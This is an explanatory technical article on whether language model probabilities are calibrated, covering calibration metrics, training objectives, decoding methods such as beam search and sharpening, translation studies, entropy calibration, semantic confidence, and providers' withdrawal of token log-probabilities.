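# Calibration of language model output probabilities, and whether calibrating to a task metric generalises beyond summarization

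## What does it mean for a language model's probabilities to be calibrated?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it computes how likely each possible next word is, and it writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The idea of calibration comes from the study of forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain. Researchers apply the idea to language models because people who rely on a model's answers want to know how often such answers are right. However, a model's own probabilities measure how likely the wording is, so a fluent but false statement can have a high probability.

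### From tokens to whole outputs

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Each number is a token probability, the probability that the token comes next given the text so far.

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole output. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the output,

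$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This product is the sequence probability, or sequence likelihood. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, then "cat" 0.2, then "slept" 0.4. The sequence probability of "The cat slept" is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 (ignoring the token that marks the end of the text). Adding "on the mat", with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, lowers the product to 0.008, even though the added words were easier to predict on average than the first three. No factor exceeds one, so extra words can never raise the product. A 50-token answer in which every token had a probability of 0.9 has a sequence probability of about 0.005.

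Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the $T$-th root, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The short sentence then scores 0.34 and the long one 0.45, so the order flips. The correction matters for beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial outputs at each step to find one with high sequence probability. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, call length normalisation essential there because models tend to underestimate the probability of longer sentences. But the normalised scores of all possible outputs no longer sum to one, so 0.45 is not the probability of any event, and there is no reason to expect 45% of outputs with that score to be right.

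### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a model is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct. Checking this requires a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. The confidence may be a token probability, a sequence probability or a verbalised confidence, which the model states as part of its answer ("I am 80% sure").

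The usual summary number is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A reliability diagram plots the same bins as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

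Discrimination, a separate property from calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half a win. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so rescaling them without changing their order does not affect it.

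The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

The measures can give different results, as an invented example shows. Two systems answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. System B gives 0.9 to five answers, all of them right, and 0.4 to the other five, only one of which is right.

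| | System A | System B | System B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidences | 0.6 on all ten | 0.9 on five, 0.4 on five | 1.0 on five, 0.2 on five |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.105 | 0.08 |

System A has a single occupied bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences don't help find the four wrong answers. System B has a worse ECE, 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.4| = 0.15, but is more useful for deciding which answers to double-check. The last column changes System B's two confidence levels to match their observed accuracy, which removes the calibration error and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Ten answers are far too few to fit such a correction reliably. In general, calibration errors of this kind are easier to fix than poor discrimination.

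The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, so better resolution can make up for worse calibration. Reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution measures how far the accuracies of the different bins are from the overall average, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers. System A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24, and System B's is 0.025 − 0.16 + 0.24.

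Real models sometimes behave like System A. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics problems. On the 842 test questions where every signal could be compared, verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Verbalised confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate. Only 28% of the answers were right, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated verbal confidence never rose above 0.50. The ECE also depended on the number of bins. For a third signal, a classifier reading the model's internal activations, using 10 bins instead of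 15 lowered the ECE from 0.050 to 0.034.

ECE can fail as a measure of calibration for long outputs. Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, computed it for T5, a Google text model, on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The ECE was 0.589 for individual tokens, which is very poor, and 0.0027 for whole summaries, which looks excellent but is almost certainly meaningless. Their formula counts an output as right only if it matches the reference, and hardly any summary does so word for word, so accuracy is close to zero. The product of a summary's token probabilities is also close to zero. Because ECE measures only the gap between these two values, it is close to zero too.

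A low ECE is therefore not enough on its own, which is why *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reads it alongside the Brier score and AUROC. Many developers report none of these metrics. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Why training on text produces calibrated text probabilities

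The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. A rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome is improper, because the expected score keeps rising as the forecast increases to 100%. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of that probability, is strictly proper. Its expected value is −0.61 for a forecast of 70%, −0.76 for 90%, and minus infinity for 100%.

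Language models learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts their parameters to make the training text as probable as possible. This is equivalent to maximising the logarithmic score. Other strictly proper scoring rules exist, but *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the logarithmic score dominates because it is the only proper rule that is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of the text that actually occurred. The Brier score in its general form depends on the probability of every possible output, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of 20 tokens. The logarithm also turns the chain-rule product into a sum, so the score of a whole text is the sum of its next-token scores. The paper avoids summing over all possible outputs by applying the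 Brier score at each token separately, where there are only as many alternatives as tokens in the vocabulary.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this training should leave a model calibrated in at least a minimal sense. They consider multiplying the probabilities of all texts above some probability threshold by a factor $s$, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. At $s = 1$, the slope of the training loss equals, in size, the gap between the total probability the model puts on those texts and the share of real text that falls among them. If there is a gap, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, and training that has settled at a minimum would already have made that change. The argument covers only one threshold, so its conclusion is weaker than a low ECE across all bins, and it assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the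 adjustment. Zhao and colleagues also point out that most datasets for tasks such as summarization contain a single target text per input, so training gives no direct evidence of how often alternative outputs occur, and the model has to generalise from other inputs.

Modern language models are first trained to predict text, then trained further. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a typical sequence in full. The base model learns only to predict text, training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then on selected data in two much shorter rounds. Post-training has several steps. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training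 makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score comes from a learned model of human judgment or, where a program can check the answer, from a fixed rule.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the logarithmic score, but it teaches the model the frequencies of a curated set of responses. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning no longer compare the model's probabilities with the frequency of text. Wagner and Abend (2025) observe in *Express Your Doubts* that the reward is for a single output rather than a distribution, so a model earns the most reward by putting all of its probability on the best response. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model, which limits this effect but does not restore the incentive for honest probabilities.

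### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show that one set of output probabilities cannot serve every purpose. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about coin tosses mention heads 75% of the time, a model that reproduces human writing should give "heads" a probability of 0.75. A model built to make the best guess at the next toss should give it 1, because always guessing the more likely side wins most often. A model meant to describe the coin itself should give it 0.6. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested whether models match the actual odds, using prompts about coins and dice in which the odds followed from the text. Even the best models matched them poorly, and their probabilities shifted with the choice of words, their order and their frequency.

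Researchers may call a language model calibrated in any of three senses. In the first, the probability the model gives a kind of text matches how often that kind of text appears in human writing. Base-model training aims for this match. However, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model meeting a condition of this sort will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. For arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from the rest of the data, the rate of falsehoods is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

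Calibration can also be measured against the correctness of answers, as in the definition above, where 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Token probabilities can serve as the confidence when one token carries the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. Free text is harder because token probabilities reflect uncertainty about the next word rather than about whether the entire answer is correct, as Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) note in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. A model asked for the capital of France may also split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration over groups of answers with the same meaning.

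The last sense of "calibration" is ranking by a quality metric. In Zhao and colleagues' sequence likelihood calibration, a model learns to give higher sequence probabilities to outputs that score better on a metric. The probabilities don't have to match any frequency. Three summaries of an article with probabilities of 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹² fully meet the goal if the better summaries have the higher probabilities. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration in the forecaster's sense, except that AUROC compares answers to different questions, while this ranking compares candidate outputs for the same input. A model could therefore rank the candidates for every article perfectly, and its user could still be unable to tell from the probabilities which articles it had summarised badly.

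### Correct, or merely faithful to the source

The metric in such a ranking need not measure truth either. In *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models*, Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues (2023) note that calibration has no generally agreed definition for generated sequences, and use the word to mean aligning sequence probability with an entailment score. That score is the probability a separate natural language inference (NLI) model assigns to the source text implying the summary. They use it as a proxy for consistency, which is whether the source supports everything in the output. One of their examples is a news story about a woman who survived a cheetah attack at a game park by playing dead. A model trained in the ordinary way produced a summary saying she was "mauled to death" and received a six-figure sum.

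That summary is both inconsistent and false, but the two faults can occur separately. A summary can be consistent but false if it faithfully repeats an article's mistake, or true but inconsistent if it adds a correct detail from outside the article, as some human-written summaries in the dataset of BBC articles do. *Improving Consistency for Text Summarization with Energy Functions* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes text that a reader cannot infer from the source from text that conflicts with knowledge of the world. Training toward an entailment score directly addresses inconsistency, but it addresses falsehood only to the extent that the source is reliable.

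One question is whether a model's probabilities can reflect an answer's correctness rather than how fluent or common its wording is. Another is whether the benefit of training them to match one metric on one task, such as consistency in summarization, extends to translation, question answering or conversation, where a good output may have no source document to agree with.

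## Do higher-probability answers tend to be right?

When a model answers different questions, its higher-probability answers are often more likely to be right, as one might expect given that most of its training text is correct. If a model solves 500 mathematics problems, for example, the solutions with higher sequence probabilities usually include a larger share of correct ones. But when Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared 32 answers to the same question, the relationship between probability and correctness averaged about zero on five of six benchmarks. Methods that search for high-probability text depend on this mostly absent relationship, because they choose among outputs for a single prompt.

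### One reference per input

Part of the reason is that the training data usually has only one human-written output, called the reference, for each input. The loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of the reference's probability, so it doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other outputs. Suppose two translation models both give the reference a probability of 0.4. Model A gives 0.5 to an equally good paraphrase and 0.1 to a mistranslation, while model B swaps those two probabilities. Both have a loss of 0.92 on this pair, even though model B's most probable output is the mistranslation.

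Training can also lower the probability of good alternatives. When a training step raises the probability of the reference's next token, it lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The score of a good synonym with a probability of 0.3 therefore falls more than that of a nonsense word with a probability of 0.001. Other training pairs may raise the synonym's score again, which is how a model learns that paraphrases are plausible. But no training pair contains two outputs for the same input with one marked as better.

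Having only one reference also makes calibration hard to check. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about the calibration of translation models. One counted how often a model's output matched the reference and found poor calibration, but it used error measures borrowed from yes-or-no classification. The other compared the model's probabilities with the distribution of human translations and found good calibration, but it was limited because a sentence has many correct translations and usually only one is on record.

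Psychologists' cloze tests avoid this problem. In these tests, many people complete the same sentence opening, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 such openings, each with at least 100 responses, to test Pythia, a family of openly released base models. Where about three in four people chose the same word, the best-matching model, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave that word a probability of only about 0.25. Rescaling the model's probabilities to cover only the words people had given left most of the shortfall. Some mismatch is unsurprising, since Pythia was trained on ordinary documents rather than answers typed in an experiment, and the larger models matched people better than the smaller ones. Still, training a model on one continuation per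 context does not automatically teach it how often people would choose the others.

### One meaning, several phrasings

Even a model whose text probabilities were perfect could give its highest probability to a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model splits its probability among three phrasings of the right answer: "Canberra" (0.25), "It's Canberra" (0.20) and "The capital is Canberra" (0.15). It gives 0.35 to the wrong answer, "Sydney", phrased only one way, and the remaining 0.05 is scattered over garbled text. The three correct phrasings total 0.60, so sampling from the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, but searching for its most probable output always gives "Sydney".

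Many decoding methods fall between these extremes. They sharpen the distribution by raising each probability to a power above one and rescaling the results to sum to one. The most familiar way is to lower the temperature, which sharpens the token probabilities at each step. A temperature of 0.25 corresponds to an exponent of 4. Sharpening has the following effect on the four main outputs in the example.

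| Exponent | Chance of "Canberra" in any phrasing | Chance of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 60% | 35% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 29% | 71% |
| No limit (most probable output only) | 0% | 100% |

Sharpening is useful because it removes the garbled text, but it also favours whichever answer has the fewest phrasings. More training on text wouldn't necessarily help, because the four probabilities may accurately reflect how people write. Adding up the probabilities of outputs that share a meaning does help, and would give "Canberra" its 0.60. A one-word answer might have only a handful of phrasings to add up, but a paragraph has so many that the probability of any one depends heavily on its wording.

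### What machine translation researchers found

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem in the 2010s. Their standard decoder was beam search, which keeps one or more partial translations, called beams, as it generates. With one beam, it takes the most probable token at each step. With more beams it searches more thoroughly, and with enough of them it would find the most probable translation.

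In work from 2017 and 2018 that Zenn and Geiping cite, translation quality deteriorated as the beam grew wider. A wider beam searches more thoroughly, so it should have improved the translations if probability tracked quality. Other work from the period found that beam search often produced repetitive text. Repetition can be highly probable because a phrase that has just occurred becomes easy to predict. Ten repeated tokens with a probability of 0.98 each have a joint probability of 0.82, whereas ten tokens of new content at 0.4 each have a joint probability of about 0.0001. A narrow beam worked better partly because it missed such repetitive outputs. Training a model to rank its outputs by quality can correct the probabilities that cause the problem.

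Searching for the most probable sequence also tends to favour outputs that stop early, even if they leave something out. Length normalisation counteracts this but can overcorrect. The beam search software that Zenn and Geiping used includes this correction, and it found much longer sequences than any other method they tried. Although beam search is designed to find probable text, those sequences had lower total probabilities and were often less accurate.

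Fomicheva and colleagues tested whether a translation's probability could be used to warn users of a bad translation. They translated Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs and had professional translators rate each result from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated positively with the average log-probability per token in every pair, with correlations ranging from 0.21 (English to German) to 0.65 (Romanian to English). The correlation was weakest for English to German and English to Chinese, the pairs with the most training data. Most of the German translations were good, so there was little variation in quality to predict.

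A moderate correlation can still allow large errors on individual answers. Two of the Estonian translations had average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.48, equivalent to typical token probabilities of 0.61 and 0.62. The translators rated the first at 62 and the second, slightly more probable one at 1. The second translation's token probabilities were very high for common function words and low for content words, but averaging hid this difference.

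A decoding method that produces better translations can give less informative probabilities. On 400 Estonian sentences, beam search produced translations with an average rating of 58.9 and a correlation of 0.48. Sampling produced much worse translations, with an average rating of 42.0, but a higher correlation of 0.53. Combining four separately trained models improved both figures, to 61.2 and 0.54, so there is no fixed trade-off.

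Fomicheva and colleagues also trained the Estonian system for 60 passes through its data and tested it after each one. Translation quality, measured with an automatic metric, levelled off, while its correlation with the model's probabilities kept weakening. Their explanation is that once a model predicts most of its training examples correctly, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident about them. This confidence carries over to new sentences, where the model is not always right.

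The same overconfidence appeared on unfamiliar text. The average log-probability was almost the same on sentences like the training data (−0.440) as on the Wikipedia sentences least like it (−0.445). Averaging over 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off widened the gap, giving −0.592 and −0.685. On the full Estonian test set, this averaging also raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.49 to 0.64. So the model contained information about which translations were doubtful, but its ordinary output probabilities captured only part of it.

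### How errors build up in long outputs

Translation systems mostly produce single sentences. Longer outputs have a further problem, because a model predicts each token from the text it has already written, whereas in training the preceding text is always written by people. After generating a slightly odd word, the model has to continue a text unlike those it learned from.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study this through a measure that Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2020. The logarithmic score from the previous section, with its sign reversed, tells us how surprising a text is to a model. The average surprise of human text is the model's log loss, and the average surprise of text that the model generates itself is its entropy. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

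$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \hat{p}}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{y} \mid x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the model, $p^*$ is the distribution of human text, and both sides also average over prompts $x$. Suppose human text costs a model 2.5 units of surprise per token. If its own text costs 4 units, it is writing things that it would find less likely than what people write, and the result tends to be incoherent. If its own text costs 1 unit, the result tends to be repetitive.

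This test measures calibration to human text, so a model could pass it while stating falsehoods. It bears on correctness because text quality falls as entropy rises. Braverman and colleagues found that entropy matches log loss early in a generated text and then climbs. They also proved that if a model's distribution diverges from that of human text by a small error $\varepsilon$, the gap between entropy and log loss can be up to $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$ at step $t$. The second term is ten times as large at token 1,000 as at token 10.

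Larger models make fewer errors at each step, but even a small risk per token adds up over a long output. Cao and colleagues first explored this with a deliberately simple model of text generation. In it, a language model draws tokens according to how often it saw them in training, and its output goes permanently wrong if it ever produces a token it saw only once. At a risk of 0.1% per token, about 10% of 100-token outputs would go wrong, and 63% of 1,000-token outputs.

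How quickly the risk falls with more data depends on how common rare items are. Word frequencies follow a power law: the frequency of the $i$-th most common word is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. With $m$ training tokens, the chance of producing a token seen only once is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps, because a larger dataset also contains more new rare words. For code, Cao and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3, so ten times as much data would cut the risk by about half.

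They then tested base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each kind and up to 1,024 tokens per sample. Entropy rose above log loss as the outputs grew longer. For articles and stories, this gap scaled with model size with an exponent of around −0.05, so it was almost as large in the largest models as in the small ones. For code, the exponent was around −0.3. The gap shrank somewhat faster in the newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with exponents of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code, possibly because their developers added a late stage of training on more selective data. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

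The fit between theory and experiment is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets, only one of which has the steeper power law. The paper calls for more datasets before anyone relies on the link. The finding that base models of very different sizes drift at similar rates on ordinary text doesn't depend on that link.

Developers get large models to write long, coherent texts by lowering the temperature, cutting off improbable tokens or training the model on instructions. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduce entropy but raise log loss on human text. The output becomes more stable but loses some of the variety of human writing. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy had fallen below log loss, so the correction had gone too far. The researchers also proved that, in theory, adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how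 uncertain the text after it would be can restore entropy calibration without raising log loss. But their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

This drift helps explain why slightly sharpening the distribution improves generated text, even though wide beam search made translations worse. Plain sampling picks too many improbable tokens, and removing them helps. Once few remain, further sharpening mostly favours repetitive text or answers that can be phrased in only a few ways.

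### Zenn and Geiping's four comparisons

The older results come mostly from translation, where quality is a matter of degree. Zenn and Geiping studied the same question in recent language models, using tasks whose answers are right or wrong. They list 14 models, although they give the total as 12 in one place. The models are base and post-trained versions of four sizes of Qwen3, two Qwen2.5 models and one Olmo 3 model, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. They used at most 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (academic subjects), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (Python programming) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

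The answers came from eight decoding methods. Four act on one token at a time: low-temperature sampling, top-k sampling (choosing among the *k* most probable tokens), top-p sampling (choosing among the most probable tokens that together reach a set probability) and ε-sampling (discarding tokens below a fixed probability). The other four favour a high probability for the whole sequence: beam search; best-of-N, which draws N outputs and keeps the most probable; and scalable power sampling and power-SMC, which both sample from a sharpened distribution over whole sequences.

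Probability and correctness can be compared at four levels, and the answers differ.

| Level | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | Model, benchmark, method and setting | The question |
| Within a sample | Model, question, method and setting | The attempt at an answer |
| Within a method | Model, benchmark and method | The setting, such as the number of beams |
| Across methods | Model and benchmark | The decoding method |

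Within a dataset, higher-probability answers were usually more likely to be correct. Post-trained models had positive correlations on nearly every benchmark, and on MATH500 the correlation was strong for both base and post-trained models. Decoding method made little difference, except for beam search. Dividing by length didn't change the pattern much either, so longer answers to hard questions don't fully explain the result.

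Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers into ten equal groups by log-probability and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. Averaging smooths out most of the noise, so these correlations are stronger than the ones over individual answers, which showed the same pattern. A near-perfect correlation between ten group averages is good evidence of a trend, but much weaker evidence that a user could trust any particular answer.

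IFEval was the exception. Base models had negative correlations, often large, so their more probable responses were less likely to follow the instructions. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models have seen little text of this kind, or that they struggle to tell a likely continuation from one that also follows the instructions. This is plausible because the instructions can conflict with ordinary writing. If a prompt forbids commas, for example, the most natural response will probably break the rule. Post-trained models had small positive correlations on IFEval.

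Among answers to the same prompt, most of the relationship between probability and correctness disappears. For each prompt, the rank correlation between the two was computed over 32 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.25. These correlations were spread evenly on both sides of zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Prompts that a model answered correctly more often tended to have more positive correlations, but with a great deal of overlap.

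A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. A model answers an easy question ten times, each with a log-probability near −20, and gets nine right. It then answers a hard question ten times, each with a log-probability near −80, and gets two right. Over all 20 answers, probability predicts correctness well because answers to the easy question have higher probabilities and are right more often. But it doesn't help choose among the ten answers to the hard question, since their probabilities are all similar.

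This also explains much of what happens when the decoding changes. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if output $y$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_\alpha$ be the distribution over whole outputs after sharpening with exponent $\alpha$. Zenn and Geiping show that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\bigl(f(y), \log p(y \mid x)\bigr).$$

The left side is the rate at which accuracy on a prompt changes as sharpening increases. The right side is the covariance between correctness and log-probability among outputs for that prompt. Sharpening therefore helps only on prompts where the more probable outputs are more often correct. In the Canberra example, if we ignore the garbled text, every correct phrasing is less probable than "Sydney", so the covariance is negative and sharpening lowers accuracy.

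**Within a method**, the paper changed one setting at a time, such as the number of beams or the N in best-of-N. This almost always produced more probable text, but accuracy went down about as often as it went up, with no pattern that held across models and benchmarks. The paper classified results by direction, so a trivial change could count the same as a large one. It recommends tuning these settings separately for each model and task.

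The comparison across methods used low-temperature sampling as the baseline and gave every other method its best setting, chosen after the results were known. Many methods beat the baseline in some cases, particularly on MATH500, but none did so reliably on all six benchmarks. The two power-sampling methods consistently found more probable sequences, but these were not consistently more accurate. Methods that work token by token often produced less probable sequences that were more accurate.

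Probabilities tend to be more informative when the model is more accurate. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and decoding method, the within-dataset correlation rose with accuracy (r = 0.66 for base models and r = 0.59 for post-trained ones). These figures should be treated with some caution because results from the same benchmark cluster together, leaving far fewer independent data points than combinations. The trend also may not hold at the highest levels of accuracy. In the translation study, English to German had the best translations but the weakest correlation, because few translations were bad enough to stand out.

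The advantage of post-trained models surprised Zenn and Geiping, since researchers usually consider base models better calibrated. Post-training can improve how a model ranks answers while making its probabilities overconfident, so the two findings are compatible. A base model's probabilities may also reflect how text usually continues, which isn't what a benchmark like IFEval measures.

The results matter for methods that use a model's own probabilities in place of an external check. In self-consistency, a model answers a question many times and the most common final answer is chosen. With low-temperature samples, giving more weight to the more probable attempts usually did worse than counting every attempt equally. Counting equally also avoids part of the phrasing problem, because it ignores the wording that leads to each final answer. Drawing the attempts from a sharpened distribution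 mostly helped on MATH500 and mostly hurt on GPQA and MMLU.

Training a model on its own high-probability answers had similarly mixed results. Zenn and Geiping fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on their own answers to half of each benchmark's questions and tested them on the other half. Training on power samples often helped on MATH500, but results varied on the other benchmarks, and plain low-temperature samples often worked better. If a model is usually wrong on a task, this training would reinforce its mistakes.

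The experiments limited answers to 3,072 tokens and turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, as the strongest models now do. With thinking mode on, many answers hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. The relationship between probability and correctness could be stronger or weaker in large reasoning models, which are more accurate but also write much longer texts, with more ways to phrase each step.

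### Who still provides token probabilities

Outside researchers would find this hard to test on the leading commercial models, because their developers have largely stopped providing token probabilities. Programmers request these through a parameter called logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists the parameter as unsupported for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude models with OpenAI's software, states that the Claude interface ignores the parameter and always leaves the logprobs field in its responses empty.

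Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. Developers later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that logprobs requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had worked until that day, were failing. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that this was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

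Some older models still returned the probabilities. J_Kvt got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, got them from GPT-5.4. The newest models also restrict decoding settings. OpenAI tells programmers to omit temperature and top-p for GPT-6.2, and Anthropic returns an error if they set a temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 or later.

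Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to download, can still read every token probability, and the experiments above on Qwen, Llama, Olmo and Pythia relied on this. If the provider of a closed model withholds these probabilities, an outsider can ask the model how confident it is, or sample several answers and check how many agree.

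## When is a model calibrated about the meaning of its answers?

Base models are usually calibrated about meaning if they answer without reasoning first. If 70% of such a model's sampled answers to a question agree, the shared answer has about a 70% chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models of almost every size they tested, and they offer an explanation that they have partly proved. However, post-training and lengthy reasoning can each make a model miscalibrated. The models most people use have been post-trained, and many of them also reason at length before they answer.

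### Semantic confidence

In the Canberra example, adding up the probabilities of the different phrasings gave the right answer its full 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues do this with a function $B$, which takes a question and an output and returns a class of meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong to one class, and "Rome" belongs to another. For a question $x$, the probability of class $k$ is the total probability of all the outputs $z$ in that class:

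$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x).$$

Nobody can list every possible output, so the researchers estimated this distribution by sampling 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The semantic confidence is the share of samples in the largest class. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", 10 mean "Rome" and 5 mean "Berlin", the model's answer is Paris and its semantic confidence is 0.7.

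Another program has to do the sorting. For most mathematics answers, a simple script extracted the final result and standardised its format. For factual questions, another language model, Qwen3-14B, judged whether two answers such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" meant the same thing. Qwen3-14B's mistakes would affect the results, since merging two different answers raises the confidence and splitting one answer lowers it.

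Let $k^*$ be the largest class and $y$ the reference answer. The model is $B$-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence level $c$,

$$\Pr\bigl[B_x(y) = k^* \,\big|\, \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr] = c.$$

For a calibrated model, the most common answer is right 70% of the time among questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7. The definition ignores the probabilities of the less common answers. A stricter version would require those probabilities to be accurate too, but with thousands of possible answers, even measuring this would be impractical.

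$B$ can be any way of grouping outputs. If it groups the answers to a multiple-choice question by letter, the definition reduces to ordinary multiple-choice calibration. A model can be calibrated for one choice of $B$ and not for another.

### Calibration and the training loss

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. We can easily improve its loss by multiplying the probability of every output in the largest class by 0.64 on each of these questions, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. The semantic confidence drops to 0.6, and the average loss falls by about 0.02 per question.

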